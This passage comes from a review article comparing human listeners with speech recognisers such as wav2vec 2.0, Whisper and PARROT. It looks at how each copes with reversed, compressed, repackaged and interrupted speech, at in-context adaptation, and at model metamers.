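| 3 times normal speed | 37 to 76 | 39 to 61 | 69 |
| Reversed 50-millisecond segments | 76 to 84 | 29 to 89 | 92 |
| Reversed 62-millisecond segments | 27 to 35 | 13 to 13 | 83 |

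The recogniser improved substantially in most conditions by learning from its own transcripts, so listeners could in principle adapt this way too. It learned nothing from the longest reversed segments, presumably because its transcripts contained too many errors. But a poor start doesn't fully explain this, since it started slightly worse with four bands of noise and still reached 74%.

The match in speed is less impressive than the match in final accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings, with up to 625 passes through each sentence, and reported only the most accurate one, while listeners had no repeated attempts.

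Correct transcripts raised the recogniser's final accuracy with the longest reversed segments from 13% to 83%. For listeners, seeing the correct sentence and hearing it replayed clearly and then with the distortion made no significant difference in any condition. The sentences were easy to predict, so listeners may already have worked out most of what they had missed. An earlier English study with less predictable sentences found a benefit.

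### Using examples in the input

In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) used Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft language model that accepts sound as well as text, without changing its weights. They gave it up to 12 short recordings with correct transcripts, followed by a recording to transcribe. The examples came either from the same speaker or from someone else with the same language background.

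With 12 examples, about 50 seconds of speech, the average word error rate across 36 speakers fell by 1.2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19.7%. More than half of the average reduction came from one Spanish-speaking person, whose error rate fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. Without that person, the reduction would be about half a percentage point, or roughly 12% relative.

These are the percentages of words wrong for several groups:

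| Speakers | No examples | 1 example | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Indian English | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Hindi speakers | 4.0 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Spanish speakers | 6.5 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Mandarin speakers | 7.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Vietnamese speakers | 11.3 | 17.2 | 10.7 |

A single example often made the model less accurate. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first had to infer the task from the unfamiliar arrangement of recordings and transcripts. In support of this explanation, adding the word "Transcription:" before each example's text reduced errors by up to 0.9 points for some groups. Part of the benefit from further examples may therefore come from learning the task rather than the accent.

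The model also made slightly fewer errors when the instructions described the speaker as non-native, even if the speaker was American. The improvement for American speakers can't have come from adapting to a foreign accent.

If the model were learning an individual's voice, examples from the same speaker should help most. With four to six examples, the error rate was 4.5% when they came from the same speaker and 5.6% when they came from another speaker. There was almost no difference with one to three examples, and the other speaker's examples were slightly better with seven or more. Roll and colleagues conclude that the model adapts first to the speaker and then to the accent.

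That conclusion rests on a single range of example counts, and the results in that range were erratic. The error rate for Korean speakers was about 15% with four or five examples but 4.3% with six. If these failures happened mostly with examples from another speaker, they could explain much of the apparent advantage of using examples from the same speaker.

It is also uncertain whether people keep a separate adjustment for each talker. *Listeners rapidly adapt to current conditions* (Chiu and Toscano, 2025) found no evidence of this in experiments with several talkers. Listeners instead moved a single boundary between sounds to suit each new talker. They could learn new categories in 48 trials and quickly unlearn them.

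This flexibility is closer to using examples in the input, which have no lasting effect, than to retraining that erases a normal [l]. However, Phi-4-Multimodal received a correct transcript with every example, which a listener in conversation does not get. A closer comparison would use the model's own transcripts and include examples from speakers with a different accent. If the examples in a different accent helped just as much, the model would not have been adapting to the accent.

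## Speech that has been reversed, compressed or interrupted

Adolfi and colleagues distorted whole sentences in seven ways that psychologists had already tried on listeners, and tested four recognisers on them. For most kinds of distortion, the recognisers' accuracy rose and fell much as listeners' accuracy does. The clearest exception was repackaging, which adds short silences to speech that is too fast to follow. The silences help people understand the speech, but they made all four recognisers less accurate.

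### Four recognisers and seven kinds of damage

The four recognisers were wav2vec 2.0, Deep Speech, Silero and Fairseq S2T. Deep Speech is a recurrent network, like Amazon's recogniser. Silero is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all along the recording. Fairseq S2T is a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder, like Whisper. wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform as input, while the other three start from a spectrogram. All four were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested on LibriSpeech recordings that were not in their training data.

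| Manipulation | What it does | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Puts the pressure values in each short window in random order | The loudness of each window | The frequencies within it |
| Local reversal | Plays each window backwards | The frequencies in each window and the order of the windows | The order of events within a window |
| Time warping | Speeds speech up or slows it down without changing its pitch | The frequencies and their order | Normal durations |
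| Mosaic speech | Averages the energy in each block of time and frequency, then shapes noise to match | The coarse pattern of energy | Detail finer than a block |
| Speech-noise chimaera | Combines the slow loudness changes of speech with the rapid vibrations of noise, or the reverse | One of the two components of speech | The other component |
| Interruption | Silences part of each window or covers it with noise | The rest of the window | The affected part |
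| Repackaging | Speeds speech up, cuts it into pieces and adds silence after each | All of the sped-up speech | Its continuous flow |

The recognisers got about 80% of the words right when the time-warping program left the speed unchanged. That is low for wav2vec 2.0, which can get more than 97% right on clean LibriSpeech recordings. The program rebuilds the waveform from a spectrogram, which may have damaged the speech slightly even at normal speed.

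Adolfi and colleagues also measured how far each manipulation moved the sound away from ordinary speech. They used sparsity, the degree to which a few moments or a few frequencies contain most of the energy:

sparsity = Σ Σ |x(i) − x(j)| / (2 × n² × average of x)

Here x(1) to x(n) are the energies at n moments, or at n frequencies, and the sums run over every pair. The sparsity of four moments is 0 if their energies are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 0.75 if they are 0, 0, 0 and 4. A click is sparse in time, a pure tone is sparse in frequency, and steady noise is sparse in neither. Ordinary speech lies between these extremes.

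Some of the damaged speech had a sparsity outside the range of ordinary speech, and so was out of distribution by that measure, yet people and recognisers still got most of the words right. But sparsity captures only part of what makes speech unfamiliar. Local reversal, which plays short segments of speech backwards, hardly changes sparsity, even though people don't naturally talk that way.

### Shuffled and reversed speech

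Shuffling was the most destructive manipulation for its size. Listeners and all four recognisers did worse as the window grew, and the speech became unrecognisable when the window reached about 2 milliseconds, or 32 pressure values at the usual sampling rate. Shuffling over that length scrambles vibrations of more than 500 cycles per second, because they complete at least one cycle within the window, and most of the frequencies that distinguish one speech sound from another are in that range. The recognisers declined at different rates but failed at about the same window length.

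People tolerate much longer windows when each is only reversed. They understand speech almost perfectly with windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and partly with windows longer than 100 milliseconds. Reversing a sound doesn't change the strength of each of its frequencies, so a reversed 30-millisecond piece of a steady vowel still sounds like that vowel. Adolfi and colleagues tested 58 window lengths, from 0.125 to 1,200 milliseconds, and found that the recognisers' performance varied with window length in closely the same way as people's.

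That agreement may not hold for every recogniser. The Mandarin recogniser that Sun and colleagues tested was at first much worse than human listeners at recognising speech with reversed 50-millisecond segments.

### Changes of speed and detail

Listeners can follow speech at up to three or four times its normal speed, though it gets harder as the speed rises, and they cope better with slowed speech than with sped-up speech. Adolfi and colleagues tested recognisers at speeds from a quarter of normal to four times normal. The recognisers did best at normal speed and worst at the two extremes, and their accuracy also fell faster when speech was sped up than when it was slowed down.

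Mosaic speech averages sound within blocks, much as pixelation averages parts of a photograph. Larger blocks make it harder to understand. People find it easier to understand than speech reversed in windows of the same duration as the blocks, and the recognisers also performed better on it. This is probably because averaging blurs a brief event, while reversal moves it to the wrong time.

To make a chimaera, a computer divides speech into frequency bands and separates each band into an envelope (the slow rise and fall in loudness) and a fine structure (the rapid vibration). When the envelopes come from speech and the fine structure from noise, listeners understand more as the number of bands increases, but they understand less with more bands when the sources are swapped. The recognisers showed both trends.

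The recognisers also matched listeners when the experimenters reversed only the envelopes in short windows and kept the original fine structure. This harmed recognition less than reversing the whole waveform. Recognition was best with windows shorter than about 50 milliseconds and had failed by about 100.

### What similar curves can show

A recogniser and a listener can respond similarly to damaged speech because of how speech is structured, even if they process it differently. Adolfi and colleagues make an analogy with recognising pictures. If the important content always sat in the same part of the frame, covering that part would impair any system that could recognise the pictures, whatever its method.

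Local reversal may be an example of this. A typical speech sound lasts a few dozen milliseconds and a syllable about 200. Reversing windows shorter than a speech sound keeps the sounds in order, but windows as long as a syllable put them out of order. Any system that needs the sounds in order will therefore do well with short windows and badly with long ones.

The resemblance is partly due to the recognisers' design. A spectrogram leaves out the order of events within each short slice of sound. Reversal on about that scale barely changes the input to Deep Speech, Silero or Fairseq S2T, so their tolerance of it is weak evidence of what they learned. Reversal does change the waveform, which wav2vec 2.0 takes as input, so that model's tolerance is stronger evidence.

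A recogniser that depended on the exact sequence of pressure values within 30 milliseconds would have failed the reversal test where people succeed. The similar curves therefore show that listeners and recognisers can both do without certain details, but not that they use the remaining information in the same way.

The comparison was also fairly loose. Adolfi and colleagues judged the match by eye, using human results from older experiments with different sentences. Each curve averages over many recordings, so it can't show whether listeners and recognisers failed on the same ones. Even a clear difference between two curves could come from a single setting, such as the length of sound that a network's filters cover, rather than from a different method of recognising speech.

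### Interrupted speech

The recognisers differed in how well they handled interrupted speech. In the main comparison, Adolfi and colleagues replaced half of each recording with silence or covered half of it with noise that had about eight times the power of the speech. They varied the window length from 2 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the affected half could consist of a few long stretches or many short ones.

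Listeners do moderately badly when the interruptions are long, because whole words disappear. They do well with windows of 10 to 100 milliseconds, because they hear part of almost every sound. Below 10 milliseconds, their accuracy drops to its lowest level, then improves slightly at the shortest windows.

Some of the recognisers had trouble in conditions that people handle easily. Their accuracy fell as the window shrank from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds, then rose quickly and was highest at about 50 milliseconds and below. wav2vec 2.0 came closest to the human pattern with both noise and silence, though it didn't match people's scores.

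The training of wav2vec 2.0 is a plausible explanation, because the network learned from recordings that were about half hidden, much like those in this test. But it was also the only one of the four models that worked directly from the waveform, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing copies of the network with and without the self-supervised training.

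### Repackaged speech

Suppose a computer speeds up a sentence by a factor of three, so that 120 milliseconds of the original lasts 40. It then cuts the fast speech into 40-millisecond packets and adds 80 milliseconds of silence after each one. Each packet and its silence together last 120 milliseconds, so the sentence takes as long as it originally did, but the speech within each packet still plays at three times its original speed.

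Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg reported in 2009 that inserting short, regular silences into fast speech makes it much easier to understand. De la Cruz-Pavía, Villegas and colleagues describe that experiment and repeat it in French and Japanese in *The role of syllabic rhythm in speech perception across languages* (2025). The original listeners heard grammatical nonsense such as "The trip talked in the old stage", so that they couldn't guess words from the meaning. Their error rate was about 50% with no silences or with silences of 160 milliseconds, but only about 20% with regular silences of 80 milliseconds.

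There were only five listeners, and they had practised on normal-speed versions of the test sentences. De la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues tested 24 French and 24 Japanese speakers, who had not heard the test sentences before. The table compares each amount of silence with none:

| Silence after each 40 ms packet | Packets per second | Duration relative to the original | French listeners | Japanese listeners |
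|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 37% of syllables correct | 61% of syllables correct |
| 20 ms | 16.7 | 0.50 | Better | No significant difference |
| 40 ms | 12.5 | 0.67 | Better | No significant difference |
| 80 ms | 8.3 | 1.00 | Better | No significant difference |
| 120 ms | 6.3 | 1.33 | Better | Worse |
| 160 ms | 5.0 | 1.67 | No significant difference | Worse |

French listeners therefore benefited over a wide range of timings, not only when the silences restored the original duration. Japanese listeners did not benefit. De la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues suggest that this is because the basic rhythmic unit of Japanese is the mora, which is often shorter than a syllable, so silences that restore a syllable rhythm would be too long. But Japanese also has far fewer possible syllables than French, which makes them easier to guess and may explain why the Japanese group did better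 without any silence.

The recognisers behaved differently from the English and French listeners. Adolfi and colleagues report that the recognisers' errors increased steadily as the silences grew longer, with no improvement when the speech regained its original duration. All four systems showed this pattern, even when the experimenters changed the compression or the length of the packets.

However, the published curve for recognisers is for speech at twice normal speed, while the human curve beside it is for speech at three times normal speed. People understand double-speed speech very well, so adding silences could help them only a little. A fairer comparison would adjust the speed until each listener and recogniser got about half the words right, then add the silences. The recognisers would probably still compare poorly with people, since they made enough errors at double speed to have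 room for improvement, but the test would show how large the difference is.

It isn't clear why the silences impaired recognition, but it may be because they resemble the closure of a [p], [t] or [k]. Repackaging puts these gaps throughout a sentence, and a network trained on ordinary speech could treat them as consonants or as breaks between words. The transcripts might contain evidence of this, such as extra plosives, but the published results give only error rates.

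### Why the silences might help people

Ghitza's explanation involves rhythms in the auditory cortex, where groups of nerve cells become more and less active together. The theta rhythm, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, is close to the rate of syllables in speech. Ghitza proposes that it locks on to the syllables, and that each cycle marks out a stretch of sound for faster rhythms to analyse. In this theory, the theta rhythm cannot follow syllables that arrive at more than about nine per second, and the silences let it lock on again.

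In *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations in determining auditory channel capacity*, Ghitza (2014) tested compressed speech using telephone numbers. Eight listeners heard seven digits and typed the last four. With no silences inserted, estimated accuracy was 99% at twice normal speed, 96% at three times and 91% at four times, but much lower at five times. The talker spoke slowly, at about three syllables per second, so three times normal speed was about nine syllables per second.

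Ghitza then repackaged faster speech so that a packet started every 110 milliseconds, or nine times a second. A syllable from this talker lasted 330 milliseconds on average. To fit one syllable's worth of speech into each packet at a compression factor of c, the durations in milliseconds must be

packet = 330 / c

silence = 110 − 330 / c

At five times normal speed, this gives 66 milliseconds of speech and 44 of silence; at eight times, about 41 and 69. At every speed from four to eight times normal, listeners did well with packets of up to about one syllable and less well with longer ones. They also did worse when one-syllable packets came at 12 or more per second. The limit was therefore about nine syllables per second, however much the computer had compressed the sound within each packet.

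A limit of nine syllables per second fits the theta account, but it doesn't show that an oscillation is responsible. Any process that needed about a ninth of a second per syllable would have the same limit, and Ghitza did not record brain activity. He also did not test slower delivery of the one-syllable packets, so nine per second is an upper limit and not necessarily the best rate.

Another behavioural experiment, *Entrained theta oscillations guide perception of subsequent speech* (2018), supports the theory more indirectly. People judge a sound partly by the speed of the speech before it. A fast sentence affected how listeners heard the next word when the sentence's syllables came at a rate within the theta range, but not when they came faster. Repackaging the faster sentence restored the effect.

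The French results fit the theta range less well. Silences of 20 milliseconds helped, though they produced 16.7 packets per second, about twice the upper end of the range. Silences of 160 milliseconds produced 5 per second, well inside the range, but gave no significant benefit. *Contextual Prediction Tunes the Tempo of Speech Segmentation* (Platonova, Dogonasheva and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 110 people in which comprehension of repackaged speech was best at about 8 to 13 packets per second, also mostly above the usual theta range.

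Platonova and colleagues also found that regular timing helped only when the cuts fell between syllables. Ghitza and Greenberg's five listeners had benefited from regular silences even though the cuts ignored syllable boundaries. If the larger experiments are right, regular timing helps only when the packets contain useful units of speech.

Brain recordings haven't established why compressed speech becomes hard to understand. Activity in the auditory cortex can follow the syllables of compressed speech at up to 14 per second, even when people understand little of it, so losing the rhythm may not be what makes fast speech unintelligible. López-Madrona et al. (2026) found that activity in early auditory cortex follows the rhythms of speech. This activity could come from an internal rhythm that synchronises with the sound, or from responses to each change in the sound.

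The landmark account, which relies on such responses, proposes that the brain uses sudden rises in loudness, such as the start of a vowel, to divide speech into units. Compression crowds these landmarks together, and silences space them out again. The account would also explain why cutting between syllables works better, since a cut within a syllable creates a false landmark.

A related proposal is that people analyse speech on two timescales at once, about 25 to 50 milliseconds and about 150 to 250 milliseconds. On this account, when compression spoils the fine detail, listeners can rely more on the slower pattern, which the silences restore. The proposal is compatible with explanations based on either rhythms or landmarks, so evidence for it wouldn't help decide between them.

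A simpler idea is that silences give people time to finish processing one packet before the next arrives. Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, cite an older finding that people identify a short vowel less well if another follows within about 80 to 160 milliseconds. De la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues object that, if only time mattered, longer silences should help more, whereas the longest helped least. But even at normal speed, speech in short pieces becomes harder to follow when the silences between them exceed about 60 milliseconds. The benefit of extra processing time and the difficulty caused by long silences could together produce the observed pattern.

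Valentini-Botinhao, Wester and colleagues (2019), in *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates*, found that fast speech was easier to understand when they shortened its silences twice as much as the speech itself. This leaves more time for the speech sounds and less between them, whereas repackaging adds silence. The two results are compatible if people need brief gaps between syllables more than long pauses between phrases, but nobody has compared the two directly.

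Restoring the rhythm of compressed speech also recovers only part of the lost intelligibility. Gransier and colleagues compressed Dutch sentences to 15.6 syllables per second, and 14 listeners got 42% of the keywords right. Adding 100 milliseconds of silence between syllables reduced the rate to 6.1 per second and improved scores by about 23 percentage points. The same listeners got 99.8% right when the speech was compressed only to 6.6 syllables per second, without added silences. The syllable rates were nearly the same, so most of the remaining errors must have come from the heavier compression of the syllables or from the gaps.

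The benefit of inserting silences shrank to about 5 points when Gransier and colleagues reduced the speech to eight bands of noise. Silences seem to help only if the packets of speech between them still have enough detail for people to identify the sounds. The researchers conclude that there is only limited evidence for any model of how the brain uses the silences.

### A model with built-in rhythms

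Dogonasheva, Doelling and colleagues (2025) built BRyBI, a computer model of speech perception based on brain rhythms. A theta rhythm and a faster gamma rhythm divide the sound into syllables and speech sounds. A slower delta rhythm, below 4 cycles per second, predicts words and phrases. *The story behind our study on rhythm-based speech processing* explains that the model reproduces the benefit of repackaging, and that restoring the timing of the phrase seems crucial to that benefit.

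BRyBI shows that a system with these rhythms can recover as people do, which none of the four recognisers did, but it does not show that the rhythms are necessary. It also leaves out much of grammar and meaning, so it demonstrates one mechanism and is not a competitor to Whisper.

The human results give mixed support to the emphasis on phrases. Ghitza's listeners recovered when each 330 milliseconds of the original took 110 milliseconds, so whole telephone numbers still played at three times their normal speed. So phrase timing can't be essential for recognising digits, though it could matter more in sentences. In French, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues also tried longer packets, each holding almost half a second of the original speech, to match the rate of phrases. Adding silence after these packets made no significant difference.

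### Would more training remove the failure?

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that different training or a larger network would not solve the problem, and that recognisers may need a substantially different design. They argue that every explanation of the human recovery involves a mechanism that current networks lack, and that four quite different networks failed in the same way.

The first part of that argument is strongest for brain rhythms, since none of the networks has an internal oscillation. It is weaker for landmarks and for two timescales, because a network can learn to detect sudden rises in loudness, and both recurrent networks and Transformers can combine short and long stretches of sound. The networks may not have learned to use these abilities on repackaged speech, but that would be a failure of training.

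The four recognisers differed in design, but all had learned from LibriSpeech, so their shared failure could come from something all four designs lack or from something missing in the audiobooks. Testing Adolfi and colleagues' conclusion about training and capacity would require training one design in several sizes and on different collections. They did neither, so the conclusion is a prediction.

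They also suggest that engineers could make recognisers more robust by adding damaged speech to the training data. Training on repackaged speech would probably raise a recogniser's scores on it, but those scores would no longer measure how the recogniser handles something unfamiliar. A better test would be to train a network on fast speech and on normal-speed speech with gaps, but never on fast speech with gaps. If adding silences then helped the network recognise fast speech, it would have recovered without being trained on that task.

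The listeners had some practice too. Ghitza's attended ten two-hour sessions and had to reach a set score in training before each test. The French and Japanese listeners heard 100 compressed sentences before they started. The recognisers had no chance to adapt, although Sun and colleagues' recogniser got better at fast speech with practice. Practice can't explain the whole human benefit, because Gransier and colleagues found the benefit too and describe no practice phase. But a recogniser that could adapt would match the listeners in most of these experiments more closely.

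All four recognisers are older than Whisper, and no published study appears to have repeated the repackaging test on Whisper or any later system. Whisper's training audio probably includes fast talkers, edited videos and calls that keep cutting out. If Whisper also got worse with added silence, that would be stronger evidence for Adolfi's prediction than results from systems trained on audiobooks. If Whisper improved, its training data would be a likely reason, because its design is similar to Fairseq S2T's.

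The closest evidence is on how the speed of earlier words affects which vowel people hear. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, played people the phrase "I heard them say" followed by a word that sounded between "pill" and "peel". Slowing the early part of the phrase made listeners more likely to hear "pill", while slowing the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before the word made them more likely to hear "peel". Native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese all showed this pattern. When the researchers varied the speed of speech for Whisper, its errors did not follow the listeners' errors. The researchers leave open whether Whisper's design or its training data is responsible.

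## Which acoustic cues listeners and recognisers rely on

An acoustic cue is a feature of sound that helps identify a word, such as the brief silence that distinguishes "stir" from "sir". A listener and a recogniser can identify the same word from different cues, and the similar performance curves in the previous section don't rule this out. To find such differences, researchers have compared which sounds people and networks confuse, removed individual cues from speech, and synthesised sounds that a network can't distinguish from speech.

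### Transcribing invented words

A listener's knowledge of real words can hide which sounds they heard. Someone who misses the [f] in "breakfast" will still write the word correctly, because no other English word fits the rest. If they miss the [f] in an invented word such as "blenifount", they can't infer it from the rest of the word, so they will probably write a different consonant or none.

Elbanna and McDermott (2025), in *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context*, used non-words to compare people with PARROT, their neural network model of human speech perception. A program altered real words to make non-words that follow English rules about which sounds can go together, and a synthetic voice read them out. People typed what they heard. The rules could still help both the listeners and PARROT, but English vocabulary was of little use.

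PARROT begins with a simulated cochlea, the part of the inner ear that converts vibration into nerve activity. Filters split the sound into frequency bands. The simulation then discards the negative half of each vibration, smooths out the fastest fluctuations, and reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds. Six convolutional layers reduce the result to 50 steps per second, and six recurrent layers pass information between those steps in both directions. At each step, one version of PARROT assigns probabilities to 39 speech sounds and a blank, and another assigns them to 26 letters and a blank. Both use CTC to produce transcripts, as wav2vec 2.0 does. Elbanna and McDermott trained PARROT on 7.5 million utterances.

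A second program converted spellings into speech sounds so that the answers could be scored. The last column below compares how well listeners and PARROT told each sound apart from the others, using d′, the measure from Samuel's restoration experiments:

| | Speech sounds wrong | Correlation with listeners across sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 31% | – |
| PARROT, trained to write speech sounds | 33% | 0.93 |
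| PARROT, trained to write letters | 35% | 0.97 |

The same sounds were easy or hard for PARROT and for people, and both made similar substitutions. *Artificial Neural Networks Generate Human-like Continuous Speech Perception* (Elbanna and McDermott, 2024) reported that PARROT's confusions correlated with those of listeners at 0.91 for consonants and 0.87 for vowels. Any two good observers will have similar confusion matrices, because both are usually right and correct answers fall on the diagonal. The 2025 paper therefore analysed correct answers and errors separately, and found strong correlations for each.

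A correlation does not measure the overall number of errors. If listeners reported a [p] as [t] 2% of the time, as [f] 5% and as [k] 8%, a network's rates of 4%, 10% and 16% would correlate perfectly with theirs, even though the network made twice as many errors. This matters little for PARROT, since its error rate was close to the listeners'. Older recognisers were much further behind. Meyer (2013) cites an earlier comparison in which a recogniser made about 2.5 times as many errors as people on a task in which vocabulary could not help.

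The 31% error rate for listeners probably overstates how much they misheard. English spelling is ambiguous, so a listener could hear a non-word correctly but type a spelling that the conversion program converted to different sounds. If the letter version's output went through the same program, the same conversion errors would affect both sets of answers, which might be why that version correlated slightly better with listeners despite making more errors.

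Viswanathan (2022) calls consonant confusions crucial for rigorously testing models of speech perception, because they are much more detailed than an accuracy score. But the [f] in "fin" and the "th" in "thin" are both weak hisses, so almost any system that works from the sound will confuse them with each other more often than it confuses either with [m]. A strong correlation between a model's confusions and listeners' confusions should therefore be compared with the correlation for a less human-like network, to find out how much of it comes from the sounds themselves.

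### Access to earlier and later sound

Elbanna and McDermott made such a comparison by removing PARROT's recurrent layers and retraining it, so that each output depended only on the short stretch of sound that the convolutional layers covered. The retrained network's confusions and its accuracy on individual sounds matched the listeners' less closely than the original network's did.

They then trained three versions that kept the recurrent layers. One passed information only forwards through the recording, so each step could draw on earlier sound. Another passed it only backwards, from later sound, and the third passed it both ways. The two-way version was the most accurate and the most like the listeners.

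Later sound helps identify a consonant because some of the cues to it come after it. The lips and tongue are still moving when the next vowel starts, so the vowel in "ba" begins differently from the vowel in "da". wav2vec 2.0 also used a later consonant when it turned "thim packet" into "thin packet", as described two sections earlier.

*A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reproduces Signatures of Human Speech Perception* (Elbanna, 2025) concludes that people identify speech sounds using a local window of time that includes what comes after each sound. The forward-only version of the model may understate how much this later sound helps. CTC does not require a network to output a speech sound at the moment it occurs, so this version could delay its output by a few steps and use some of the later sound too.

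However, the version with the most context was also the most accurate. A network that makes errors people don't make will be both less accurate and less like people, whatever the reason for those errors. Comparing one-way and two-way networks with equal error rates, perhaps by stopping the training of the better one early, would show whether two-way context makes the remaining errors more like those people make. The experiment also doesn't measure how far ahead in the speech the useful information extends.

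### Removing one cue at a time

Comparing confusions shows whether two observers find the same sounds alike, but not which features make them alike. A more direct method is to remove or alter one feature and measure how much performance suffers. *Psychometric testing on Automatic Speech Recognition systems*, by Weerts, Rosen and colleagues, applies this method in a series of listening experiments with three recognisers: wav2vec 2.0, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, and a hybrid of a neural network and a hidden Markov model.

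Clipping is one of the simplest manipulations. Peak clipping limits how far the pressure can go in either direction, while centre clipping silences everything close to zero. For a pressure value x and a limit c, a simple version of each is

peak clipping: y = c if x > c, −c if x < −c, and x otherwise

centre clipping: y = 0 if |x| < c, and x otherwise

Peak clipping reduces values beyond a limit to that limit, while centre clipping sets values within the limit to zero. With a limit of 4, the values 1, 3, −6 and 10 become 1, 3, −4 and 4 after peak clipping, and 0, 0, −6 and 10 after centre clipping. Peak clipping distorts loud vowels but leaves quiet consonants such as [f] intact, whereas centre clipping can delete those consonants and leave the vowels recognisable. The accuracy a listener or recogniser loses under each type of clipping therefore depends on whether it relies more on the loud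 or the quiet parts of speech.

Other tests in the series measured spectral invariance, which is the ability to recognise speech despite changes to its frequencies, and the use of two cues, temporal fine structure and periodicity. Temporal fine structure is the rapid vibration under the slow rise and fall in loudness. Periodicity is the regular repetition of the waveform, which occurs in a vowel because the vocal cords open and close at regular intervals, and is absent from a whisper. All three recognisers differed from people on all three measures.

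Older recognisers may miss some acoustic cues because those cues are missing from their input. Meyer (2007) describes the standard method of the time, which analyses 30 milliseconds of sound every 10 milliseconds and keeps 13 numbers each time. This reduces one second of speech from 16,000 pressure values to 1,300 numbers and discards the phase and the fine detail of the spectrum.

Wav2vec 2.0 used fine structure and periodicity differently from people, even though it takes the raw waveform as input. Its training is a more likely explanation than information missing from that input. In quiet, people can follow speech from the slow rise and fall in loudness alone. *Importance of Different Temporal Modulations of Speech* (2022) reports that these slow changes carry the most information, according to both a statistical analysis of raw speech and the performance of recognisers. Fine structure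 matters more when several people are talking, because it helps listeners work out which sounds belong to which voice. Weerts and colleagues tested a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, in which the reader speaks without competing voices.

A network trained among competing voices behaves more like people. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to recognise one talker's speech in a crowd, using sound from two simulated ears and a cue indicating which talker to follow. The training did not reward the network for imitating people, but its performance was human-like across many real-world conditions.

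*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* includes tests with altered harmonicity, which disrupts the regular spacing of frequencies in a voice. A voice with a pitch of 100 cycles per second normally has energy at 100, 200, 300 and so on, which helps listeners hear these frequencies as one voice. Other tests placed words in 43 kinds of background sound, with the background 3 dB stronger than the speech. This work doesn't isolate the effect of competing voices, because the paper's network also differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its input and design.

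Weerts (2021), in *Features of hearing*, concludes that none of the tested recognisers is a good model of human speech recognition, but that some might help answer narrower questions. For example, a recogniser could show that speech contains a cue sufficient to identify a word, even if people rely on something else.

### Sounds that a network treats as identical

Feather, McDermott and their colleagues developed a method that doesn't require experimenters to guess which cues matter, as removing cues does. They search for any sound that produces the same activity in a network as a given recording of speech, then play that sound to people.

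Metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same. The idea comes from colour vision, where a suitable mixture of red, green and blue light can look exactly like a single wavelength of yellow light, because most people have only three types of colour receptor and both lights affect all three equally. MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019) explains that the researchers replaced the human observer with a network and called the results model metamers.

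Metamers exist because networks discard information. Suppose one stage of a network adds two numbers and passes on only the total. The inputs 3 and 1 give 4, and so do 100 and −96, so all later stages process the two pairs identically. A recogniser has to discard some differences, such as those between two people saying the same word. Metamers show whether it has also discarded differences that matter to listeners.

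Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied two convolutional networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Both start with a simulated cochlea. To make a metamer, a computer plays a network some ordinary speech and records the activity A at one stage. It then plays very faint random noise, records the activity A′ at the same stage, and measures the mismatch:

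mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.5), the mismatch is 0.5/5, or 0.1. The computer finds the small change to the noise that would reduce the mismatch fastest, makes that change and repeats the process 24,000 times. The largest permitted change halves after every 3,000 steps so that the search can settle. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

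Since the match is never perfect, Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the original were far more similar than its responses to two random recordings. They checked this with three measures of similarity and a million random pairs. The network also had to choose the same word for the metamer as for the original speech.

Twenty people then listened to the sounds and chose from 793 words, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. In earlier laboratory tests of the same task, people had identified about 86% of ordinary clips. Metamers from the early stages of the networks were easy to recognise, because those stages discard little information and the metamers closely resembled the original speech. Listeners recognised far fewer metamers from later stages and almost none from the last stages, which sounded like noise, although the network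 identified them as well as it did ordinary speech.

The two networks therefore recognise words in many sounds where people would not. However, the method finds sounds that don't occur in ordinary life, so it doesn't show that the networks use different cues from people to recognise normal speech. A network could rely on the same gap in "stir" as a listener does and also respond to strange sounds that have the same effect on it. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often behave like people on natural sounds but differ on sounds far from their training data.

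People might also have peculiar metamers, but nobody can search for them in the same way because the search requires complete access to the observer's internal activity. If every recognition system had its own peculiar metamers, the result would not be specific to machines. Feather and colleagues reply that changing a network's training or design can make its metamers much easier to recognise, so peculiar metamers are not inevitable. This is a reasonable argument that human hearing could lack them, but not direct evidence that it does.

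Feather and colleagues also played each network's metamers to other networks, and the results support the view that these blind spots are specific to each network. The other networks generally recognised the same metamers that people did. If all the networks had shared one non-human strategy, they would have recognised each other's metamers even when people could not.

The metamer test can rule out a model of human hearing, but passing it is only weak evidence for the model. A network that simply copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original recording. Failure also has more than one possible cause. For example, a network trained only to name words does not need to retain information about the voice, whereas human hearing may retain it and represent the word and the voice separately.

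Feather and colleagues used the activity of 17 auditory networks to predict responses in the human auditory cortex. How well a network predicted those responses was almost uncorrelated with how recognisable its metamers were to listeners (r = −0.06). In the part of the cortex that responds to speech, the correlation was 0.58, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for tests of several areas.

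### Changes that listeners barely notice

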